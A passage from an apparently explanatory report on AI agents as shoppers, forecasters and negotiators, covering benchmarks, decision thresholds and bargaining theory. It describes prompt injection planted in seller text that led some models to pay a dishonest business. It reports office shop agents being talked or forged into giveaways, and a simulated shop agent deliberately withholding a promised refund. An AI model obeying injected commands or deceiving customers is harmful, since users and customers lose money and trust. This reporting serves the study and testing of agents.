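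Bansal and colleagues attribute part of the decline to how agents handle offers. Agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepted the third. The economist Herbert Simon called this behaviour satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. It is often sensible for people, whose time is scarce, and it does no harm if the later offers are no better. It makes less sense for an agent that can easily wait for two more messages. It also rewards businesses for answering fast, even if their food is worse or more expensive.

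These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. The closest newer evidence is mixed. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between tools, the outside services an agent can call on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tool with a description full of sales language 68% of the time, and a DeepSeek model chose it 95% of the time. An agent with no preference would have chosen it half the time. GPT-5.4 mini strongly favoured the tool listed first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the one listed second. A "Sponsored" label made the sales language much less effective, so the models did discount advertising when it was labelled.

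### A taste for machine-written text

Agents also respond to whether a human or a language model wrote a description. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models write new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, using the facts in the original human-written ones. They then asked models to choose between two offers of the same product, one with each description, and showed each pair in both orders. They did the same with abstracts of scientific papers and later with film summaries.

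In the version published in 2025, every model preferred products with GPT-4's descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges chose them only 36% of the time, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a re-analysis of the data. If GPT-4's text were simply better written, people should have preferred it too. That explanation is harder to dismiss for scientific abstracts, because human judges in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, 60% of the time. The human judges were a small group of research assistants, not shoppers or scientists choosing for themselves.

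Żatuchin found little evidence that models favour their own writing. The study compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose other models' text, adjusting for how appealingly each model writes and how much each selector likes machine text. The difference was only 1.9 percentage points, and the data were compatible with zero. The experiment would very likely have detected a difference of five points. So the models mostly prefer the same text, and a seller doesn't need a separate description for each of them.

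People who write their own listings could be at a large disadvantage. If two neighbours advertise identical bicycles and only one uses a model to write the advert, buyers' agents with these preferences would choose the model-written advert at least three times out of four. The other neighbour can use a model too, at very little cost. But if the human judges were typical, a model-written advert would put off some of the people who read adverts themselves, so a seller who deals with both agents and people has to choose which to write for.

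Job applicants have less choice, because they often can't tell whether a person or a program will read their application first. In 2025, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Laurito and colleagues didn't test job applications, but they warn that paying for a good model could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market. The models they tested are now old, however, and developers could train newer ones to judge a product regardless of how its description is written.

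### Whether a shopping agent stays in role

An agent that deals with a seller has to keep representing its user while the seller tries to influence it. Alavi and Nozari use the term role coherence to mean that an agent's questions and judgements fit the person it shops for. Their headphone experiment also provides evidence of this, because another model could infer from the conversations what buyers would pay. It could hardly have done so if the agents had shopped generically. The result held when the researchers wrote alternative descriptions of the buyers and reworded the instructions.

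An agent can stay in role and still fail to follow its mandate, though. One buyer was a graduate student with a limit of $50, for whom "every dollar matters" and who couldn't justify premium features. In the conversation that Alavi and Nozari print, the student's agent sounds thrifty, but it also invents study sessions of six to eight hours and, after the seller mentions comfort, considers paying $90. The model that read these conversations estimated the student's limit at $88 on average. A real student might have welcomed the question about comfort but still wanted the agent to stop at $50.

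All the agents in this study ran on one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and talked for at most four turns. Longer negotiations would be a harder test. The researchers told the buying agent that it was the customer, not a sales assistant, to keep it from taking the wrong role. In Magentic Marketplace, the open model Qwen3-14b did mix up its role, and criticised its own actions while carrying them out.

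### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers can now write product descriptions to persuade AI buying agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent the sales figures and asked it to reword one product's description without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by nearly 24 points.

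Counting how often agents choose a product can hide how much such wording costs the buyer. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered agents two equivalent products, added a sentence to one of them and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording looked equally powerful at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, the buyer would overpay by $1.60 at the low end and $21.40 at the high end.

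Some of these sentences contain information. A product with 100,000 customers may well be better than an unknown one, if the claim is true. The agents' preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" is harder to defend, because the two sentences mean the same thing. That preference produced one of the largest premiums. The study used mostly older models, such as GPT-4o, so the exact premiums may be out of date.

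An attacker can also put commands to the agent in text it will read, which is known as prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the seller's page as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Bansal and colleagues tested such commands alongside fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business. More capable models were generally harder to fool, but the researchers chose their tricks in advance, and real attackers can keep trying until something works.

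### The office vending machine

People can also mislead an agent through ordinary conversation. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat program. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away some goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

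In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, the shop used newer models and better tools and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, but this helped less because the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

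A similar agent faced a tougher setting in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters persuaded it to drop its prices to zero and give away a PlayStation. It lost more than $1,000. After a manager agent was added, the reporters got free snacks again by forging documents from an invented board of directors. Most customers wouldn't try to break the system for fun, as the employees and journalists did, but a fraudster would have a stronger motive and more patience.

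Agents running simulated shops have since done much better. In a test by Andon Labs in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It also promised a customer a refund but deliberately didn't pay it, so an agent that nobody can talk out of its money may still deal dishonestly.

### Human shoppers and uniform mistakes

People also fall for badges and prominent positions. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which preselected options and information about other buyers changed what people bought. Agents should therefore be judged on whether they do worse than the shoppers they replace.

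*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people on the same 50 pairs of products. A higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 5 percentage points for people and 62 for GPT-5. A lower price raised it by 9 points for people and 25 for GPT-5. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more easily swayed than people. But choosing the cheaper or better-rated product is hard to call a mistake when the user has stated no preference. The human participants were also paid volunteers who didn't have to live with their choices.

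The comparison between people and agents is fairer for persuasive phrases and offers, such as "This product is a best seller!", which shifted people's choices by about 10 points. Eight of the 17 models reacted more strongly than people, with Claude Sonnet 4 highest at 37 points, and nine reacted less. The agents' reactions were much larger when the two products had the same price and rating, but the researchers didn't test people that way. Telling agents that the user distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of these phrases. But agents tended to treat any stated preference as decisive, so a user who mentions a tight budget may get the cheapest product even when a slightly more expensive one is far better.

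Even if agents and people erred equally often, the agents' errors would be more alike. A single user loses the same amount on average whether or not others make the same mistake, but sellers can exploit the similarity. A phrase that works on one copy of a model will probably work on most of the others, so sellers have more reason to search for one than they would with human shoppers, whose responses vary more. The mistaken purchases can then earn the product a best-seller badge, which attracts still more agents.

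On the other hand, researchers can find a uniform error with a few thousand automated trials, and a single update can remove it. This only helps if someone reruns the trials after each update, because an update can also introduce a new error for everyone, as when Gemini switched from the bottom row to the top.

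## Leaving prediction to machines

Many of an agent's choices depend on a forecast, although even a perfect estimate of the probabilities wouldn't settle what to do. The agent that books the Lisbon trip has to estimate how likely a strike is to ground the flight, and the agent that buys a bicycle has to estimate what the seller will accept. In 2024 the best language models predicted world events about as well as ordinary members of the public, and by late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with expert human forecasters.

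### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction, which is working out how likely each outcome is, and judgement, which is working out how much each outcome matters (economists call this determining the payoffs). They treat recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. Judgement still takes effort, because someone has to think about what each outcome would mean.

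Suppose the Lisbon traveller hears that his airline's staff may strike on Thursday. His agent can switch him to another airline today for $100. If he doesn't switch and the strike goes ahead, he'll have to buy a last-minute seat for $500.

Let *p* be the probability of a strike. C1 is the cost of acting needlessly, here $100. C2 is the cost of failing to act when he should have. That is $400 and not $500, because switching would have cost him $100 anyway. On average, switching wastes (1 − *p*) × C1 and staying put wastes *p* × C2. He should therefore switch if *p* × C2 is the larger of the two, which is the same as

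*p* > C1/(C1 + C2).

The threshold is 100/500, or 20%. If the forecast is 12%, he should stay put.

Suppose he is flying to his sister's wedding, and missing it would be as bad for him as losing $10,000. C2 is then $9,900 and the threshold falls to 1%, so at 12% he should certainly switch. The two cases have the same forecast and differ only in the judgement.

Someone has to set the threshold, even if a machine supplies the probability. If the company behind the agent tells it to switch only when a strike is more likely than not, the threshold is 50%, which is right only if C1 equals C2. The company has in effect decided, perhaps without anyone there noticing, that being stranded is no worse than wasting $100. A threshold *t* implies that C2 is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as large as C1, so a 5% threshold means that failing to act is 19 times as bad as acting needlessly. A more accurate forecast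 can't fix a bad threshold. Even if a forecast of 12% is correct, an agent following the 50% rule won't switch, and about one wedding guest in eight will miss the wedding.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A single outcome can't show whether she is calibrated, since the strike could go ahead even if 12% was a good forecast.

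Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose strikes hit two of the traveller's next ten flights. One forecaster gives every flight a 20% chance of a strike. Another gives four flights a 50% chance and six flights no chance, and both strikes fall among the four. Both forecasters are calibrated, but an ordinary traveller pays $1,000 with the first, whether he switches every time or never, and only $400 with the second, by switching just the four flights at risk.

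The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures this difference. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, explains. The first forecaster in the example scores 0.64 on each strike and 0.04 on each of the other flights, for an average of 0.16. The second scores 0.25 on four flights and 0 on six, for an average of 0.10. The score also rewards honesty, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 12% gets the best expected score by answering 12%.

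However, the Brier score does not measure how much an error harms the person deciding. If the true chance of a strike is 2% and a forecaster answers 0.1%, her expected score worsens by less than 0.0004, but the wedding guest, whose threshold is 1%, makes the wrong choice. Good average scores are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is reliable about rare disasters.

### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison between AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are only about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training text. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which come from forecasting sites.

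The human experts are superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research from 2015 in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that superforecasters clearly outperformed the models. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122, according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026). That model had access to forecasts from a human crowd, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

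The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that in October 2025, after the institute had started adjusting scores for question difficulty, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The typical member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. A later post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and extrapolated that the models would close it in November 2026, give or take about a year.

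AI systems closed the gap with superforecasters slightly earlier than projected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from the start-up Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results, which is less surprising because these questions reward looking up a lot of data.

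"Indistinguishable" is a modest claim, since a test may be too small to detect a difference. The institute last asked the superforecasters for predictions in 2024, and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their views. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

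Another concern is that forecasters can score well by copying. For each market question on ForecastBench, they see a recent market price, which is itself a forecast by people betting money. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) calculates that repeating this price would score about 71 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than that. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill on these questions came from the market price.

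Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Both therefore seem to have added information that the market price didn't contain, although the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 questions. This makes Cassi's result fairly impressive, but it doesn't show how well the system would predict things that have no market, such as whether a particular seller in Queens will take $95 for a bicycle.

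### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which human professionals and bots answer the same questions over the same months and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, ten of its Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

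The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 41% where the Pros gave 50%. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would not overtake its Pros until mid-2027. But the bots scored −1.25 that spring, and Metaculus reports that the difference was too small to rule out luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the newest score, −0.26.

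In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). The multiple-choice figure means little because there were only nine such questions.

Individual Pros also remain stronger than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts helps the bots catch up only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

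The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, attracted more attention. Hindustan Times reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Pro tournaments are better evidence, and they suggest that AIs and professional forecasters are nearly equal on questions that resolve within a few months.

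Machine forecasts are far cheaper and faster than human forecasts of equal accuracy. A report from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### The forecasts that decisions need

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but a person making a decision usually wants to know how the outcome depends on what she does. The bicycle agent, for example, needs to know how likely the seller is to accept an offer of $90, and how likely to accept $100. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The researchers thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional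 questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Bicycles with higher offers may sell more often because they are better bicycles with more eager buyers, or because higher offers persuade sellers, and only the second explanation is a reason to offer more. Researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI can separate cause from correlation, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

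Long-range forecasts are also largely untested, because too little time has passed to check them. Good Judgment points to another weakness, reliance on market prices, which may matter in unusual situations. It reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US central bank, and that the system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the markets' accuracy. In September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was below 90% for a while. The bank did cut rates, so the superforecasters scored best, but one event can't show that their certainty was justified. If there had been no cut, they would have had the worst possible Brier score.

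### Whether people should override the machine

The question of when to trust a prediction over a person predates language models. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on New York City arrest records to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if a judge released them. They estimated that using the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42% without more missed dates. They had to estimate these figures statistically because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. Choosing between the two goals also depends on how much harm missed court dates and jail each do, which the program could not determine.

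Judges who see a program's advice can reject it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in 2023 that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the program when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A judge may not know beforehand which group she is in, and so whether she should override the program.

People don't consistently trust machines too much or too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human. The same researchers later found that people used a model more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. But Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced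 forecasters discounted the advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

People often forecast better with a machine's help than alone. In a 2024 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people forecasting questions. Those who could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident helped.

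In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. These experiments used older systems. If AI forecasters are now as good as experts, they are better than most people, whose corrections will more often do harm.

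Averaging a machine's forecast with a less accurate person's can make it worse. If the machine gives an event an 80% chance, the person gives it 40%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36. The average forecast of 60% scores 0.16, much better than the person's score but much worse than the machine's. Averaging can beat both, but only if one often guesses too high when the other guesses too low.

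A person should still override a forecast when she knows something it doesn't take into account. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. People make such exceptions too often, though. They treat an ordinary detail as decisive when the formula already accounts for it or when it hardly matters.

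People sometimes override an agent's advice even though they accept its forecast. For example, an agent might tell a wedding guest that there is a 12% chance of a strike and advise him not to change his plans. He may agree with the 12% but consider that risk high enough to change them. A study that scores only accuracy would count his decision as a mistake if the strike didn't happen.

Agents can depart from their own forecasts too. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup and reports that 24% of the bets went against the outcome that the agent's own reasoning favoured. Such a bet can be sensible. If a contract that pays $1 costs 20 cents, the buyer stands to lose 20 cents or gain 80, so buying is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 20%. An agent that gives a team a 30% chance should therefore buy, even though it expects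 the team to lose. The company also calculates that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. If correct, this is stronger evidence that agents don't fully act on their forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The threshold rule assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. This assumption is safe for the traveller, because he won't cause a strike by switching airlines. It fails when many people, or one powerful institution, act on the same forecast. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues described such cases mathematically and called them performative prediction.

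A bank's forecast can help make itself true if the bank charges riskier borrowers more interest and the higher payments make them more likely to default. In an invented example, the true chance of default is 5% plus half of whatever the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 5%, then 7.5% of borrowers default. After retraining on the new data, its model predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. The process settles at 10%, where the prediction is perfectly calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the forecast.

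The bank could get a better (lower) Brier score by forecasting less honestly. At the stable forecast of 10%, its expected score is 0.09. If it predicted 0% and charged accordingly, 5% of borrowers would default and the score would be 0.05. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable forecast from an optimal one, which has the best score when its effect on the outcome is included.

A traffic forecast can make itself wrong. If a navigation app predicts a jam on the bridge, drivers take the tunnel and the bridge stays clear. Suppose the chance of a jam is 90% minus 0.8 times the chance that the app announces. When the app announces 90%, the true chance drops to 18%. If it then announces 18%, drivers return to the bridge and the chance rises to about 76%. The swings shrink until the forecast settles at 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about traffic could get the same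 score by always answering 50%, but the app's poor score comes from the drivers' reactions, not a lack of skill.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the model meets certain technical conditions. If the drivers reacted more strongly, with a number above 1 in place of 0.8, the swings would grow.

AI forecasts have probably begun to have such effects in finance. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says that customers already use its forecasts when they trade, and that this probably has a small impact. An AI that uses market prices may then be relying partly on other AIs' forecasts, which would make the price a less independent check than it was on ForecastBench. The effect would be stronger if the models gave similar answers.

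### What happens to human judgement

Agrawal and colleagues argue that cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult. The strike example supports this up to a point. If strikes ground one flight in 200 and nobody can predict which, every flight has a 0.5% chance of being grounded. That is below both the ordinary traveller's 20% threshold and the wedding guest's 1% threshold, so neither should switch, and neither gains anything from having worked out his threshold.

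Now suppose a better forecaster can identify the one flight in 20 that has a 10% chance of a strike, and the rest are safe. The wedding guest should switch if his flight is one of the risky ones, but the ordinary traveller shouldn't. Better prediction has made judgement valuable. But if the forecasts became perfect, every probability would be 0% or 100%, and both men would switch only when a strike was certain. They would need to know that being stranded is worse than paying $100, but not how much worse.

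Forecasts of human affairs are far from perfect, so better prediction will probably keep making judgement more valuable for some time. But users won't necessarily do more of the judging.

An agent can check for strikes, storms, fare rises and overbooked hotels every hour, and each forecast needs its own threshold for acting. Few travellers will set dozens of thresholds, so most will accept the defaults. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that in complex situations, the effect of better prediction on judgement depends heavily on whether it allows decisions to be automated. A person making the decision can wait for the forecast and consider only the outcomes that are still likely, but if the agent decides, someone must decide in advance how bad each outcome would be, and that will often be the developer.

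The rival view is that machines will take over judgement too, because they can predict it. If the traveller switched flights at forecasts of 12% and 25% but not at 8%, his threshold probably lies between 8% and 12%. The agent can infer, without being told, that C2 is between about 7 and 12 times C1 for him. Mantic's co-founder also says that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future, so they may increasingly influence which risks people consider.

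The inference depends on the traveller's past choices, which can be misleading. He may have switched at 12% because the other flight left at a better time, and none of his past trips would show that this one is for a wedding. The agent is predicting what he would choose, and that prediction can be wrong in the same ways as a forecast of a strike. If he rarely weighs such trade-offs himself, he may also become worse at noticing when the prediction is wrong.

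People who commission forecasts also exercise judgement when they choose the question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed. To make the question precise, the author asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system answered 7%. At those odds, a $500 million project would be worth funding on average if success were worth more than about $7.1 billion, even if partial progress were worth nothing. Under this wording, a 40% fall would count as failure, although most people who had fewer colds would be glad of it.

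## How agents bargain

An agent that has forecast what price a seller will accept still has to get the seller to agree to it. It has to push for a good price without losing the deal. Economists worked out much of the theory of this problem long before language models could negotiate.

### Reservation prices and surplus

Suppose a man will sell his bicycle for no less than $40, and a woman will pay up to $80 for it. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The surplus is the total gain from a deal, here $80 − $40 = $40, and the price determines how they share it. At $60 each gains $20, and at $70 he gains $30 and she gains $10. If she would pay no more than $35, there would be no surplus, and a good agent for either of them would walk away.

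Usually neither side knows the other's limit, and both have reason to misstate their own. If he insists that he can't take less than $65 and she insists that she has only $50, they may lose a deal worth $40. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private and may or may not overlap, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless someone forces the parties to take part or subsidises them. For example, if each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, even the best rules produce a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, so on average the parties miss about 16% of the possible gains. The proof applies to software as well as people, so even perfect agents would sometimes miss worthwhile deals.

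### Patience and speed

The theory is simpler if both sides know the limits and only have to divide the surplus. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns making offers. Accepting an offer ends the game, and rejecting it means waiting a round to make a counteroffer. Players value money less if they get it later, and a discount factor measures how much less. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values $10 in the next round the same as $9 now.

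The buyer could threaten to refuse any price above $45 forever, which would leave her $35 of the $40. But Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, a set of lecture notes, shows why such threats are empty. If her discount factor is 0.8, then $35 in the next round is worth only $28 to her now, so she should accept an offer that leaves her $29, whatever she has threatened. Once both players ignore threats that nobody would carry out, only one division remains. The player who makes the first offer gets a share of

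(1 − *d*1)/(1 − *d*1*d*2) if the roles are reversed, and

(1 − *d*2)/(1 − *d*1*d*2)

 if the seller goes first. Here *d*1 is the seller's discount factor and *d*2 is the buyer's, and reversing the roles means that the buyer goes first.

The formula follows because whoever makes an offer needs to give the other side only what waiting would be worth to them. Let *x* be the seller's share when he makes the offer and *y* the buyer's share when she does. He leaves her 1 − *x*, which must equal *d*2 × *y*, and she leaves him 1 − *y*, which must equal *d*1 × *x*. Solving the two equations for *x* gives the seller's share.

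If the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8, a seller who makes the first offer gets 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%, of the $40 surplus. His share is $28.57, so the price is $68.57. The buyer gets $11.43. She would gain no more by waiting, because her own offer would bring her $14.29 a round later, which is worth 0.8 × $14.29, or $11.43, to her now. If she went first, the price would be $65.71, so the first move is worth $2.86. Her impatience costs her $7.52, because the seller would get only $21.05 by going first if her discount factor were also 0.9.

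Software makes the first move matter even less. When agents answer within a second, the surplus loses almost no value between rounds, so both discount factors are close to 1 and two equally patient sides split it almost evenly. But speed doesn't remove differences in patience. If an hour's delay costs the buyer 1% of the surplus and the seller 0.5%, the seller gets about two-thirds of it, however quickly the agents exchange offers. The cyclist who sent the agent may be walking to work until it reaches a deal. If it represents her faithfully, and the seller knows her situation, it bargains as though it were as impatient as she is.

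Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round, which better describes a person haggling with a program. Suppose each round costs a shopper $2 of her time and costs the shop one cent to run its program. If the program makes the first offer, the shop gets the whole surplus. If the shopper makes the first offer, she gets one cent. This extreme result assumes that both sides know everything about each other and calculate perfectly, but it suggests why someone bargaining with a program that costs so little to run might want one of her own.

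People don't bargain quite as the theory predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. The players tended to refuse lopsided offers. A seller's agent that asks a human buyer for 71% of the surplus may therefore get nothing.

### Why a tougher delegate can win more

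In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a buyer sends a friend with orders to pay no more than $50, then turns off her phone. If the seller believes this, he should take the $50, since he would otherwise get nothing. If she had come herself, he might have held out for $60 or $70. According to Hadfield and Koh, people often do best when someone less desperate for a deal bargains for them.

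Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied this idea to the owners of competing firms, who choose how to pay their managers. Suppose two firms make the same product for $40 a unit, and the market price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 20 units at $60 and earns $400. If one owner instead pays her manager partly for sales, he produces 30 units. The other manager, who knows about the bonus, cuts back to 15 because producing more would push the price down further. The first firm then earns $450 and its rival $225.

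The rival's owner can do the same. In equilibrium, both owners put a 30% weight on sales, the price drops to $52, and each firm earns $288. Each owner chose sensibly, but both would have been better off if neither could change her manager's incentives.

A tough delegate doesn't always help. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners want managers who keep prices high, because this encourages the rival to raise prices too. Toughness helps when the other side responds by backing down, as a seller may do if he believes $50 is the most he can get.

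A limit on an agent's authority helps it bargain only if the other side believes the limit is real. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* argues that the strategic benefit of delegation disappears unless the parties can credibly rule out secret agreements. A shopping agent may claim that it isn't authorised to pay more than $50, but its user can usually change that limit with one message, and the seller can't see the user's instructions. If many agents make such claims, sellers will learn to ignore them.

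Commitments can also shift the advantage from the player who moves first to the one who moves second. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models two players who visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. In the model's limiting case, with discount factors of 0.9, the first mover gets 47.4% of the surplus, compared with 52.6% without commitments.

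### When both users choose toughness

People can give a human delegate only limited incentives, but they may be able to choose an AI agent's goals much more freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. In the bicycle example, suppose the buyer and the seller each choose a mild or a tough agent to divide their $40. Two mild agents get $20 each, while a tough agent facing a mild one gets $30 and the mild one gets $10. Two tough agents also get $20 each when they agree, but they fail to agree 40% of the time, so each user can expect 0.6 × $20 = $12.

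| | Seller picks mild | Seller picks tough |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer picks mild | $20 each | Buyer $10, seller $30 |
| Buyer picks tough | Buyer $30, seller $10 | $12 each on average |

If the seller picks a mild agent, the buyer gets $30 with a tough agent and $20 with a mild one. If he picks a tough agent, she gets $12 with a tough agent and $10 with a mild one. She should pick a tough agent either way, and so should he. When both do, they expect a total of $24 of the $40, so $16 of surplus is lost. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

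The dilemma depends on how often tough agents fail to agree. If *f* is the failure rate, two tough agents get (1 − *f*) × $20 each on average. Only when *f* is below 50% is this more than the $10 a mild agent would get against a tough one. At a failure rate of 70%, for example, a tough agent can expect $6 against another tough agent, so it would do better to be mild.

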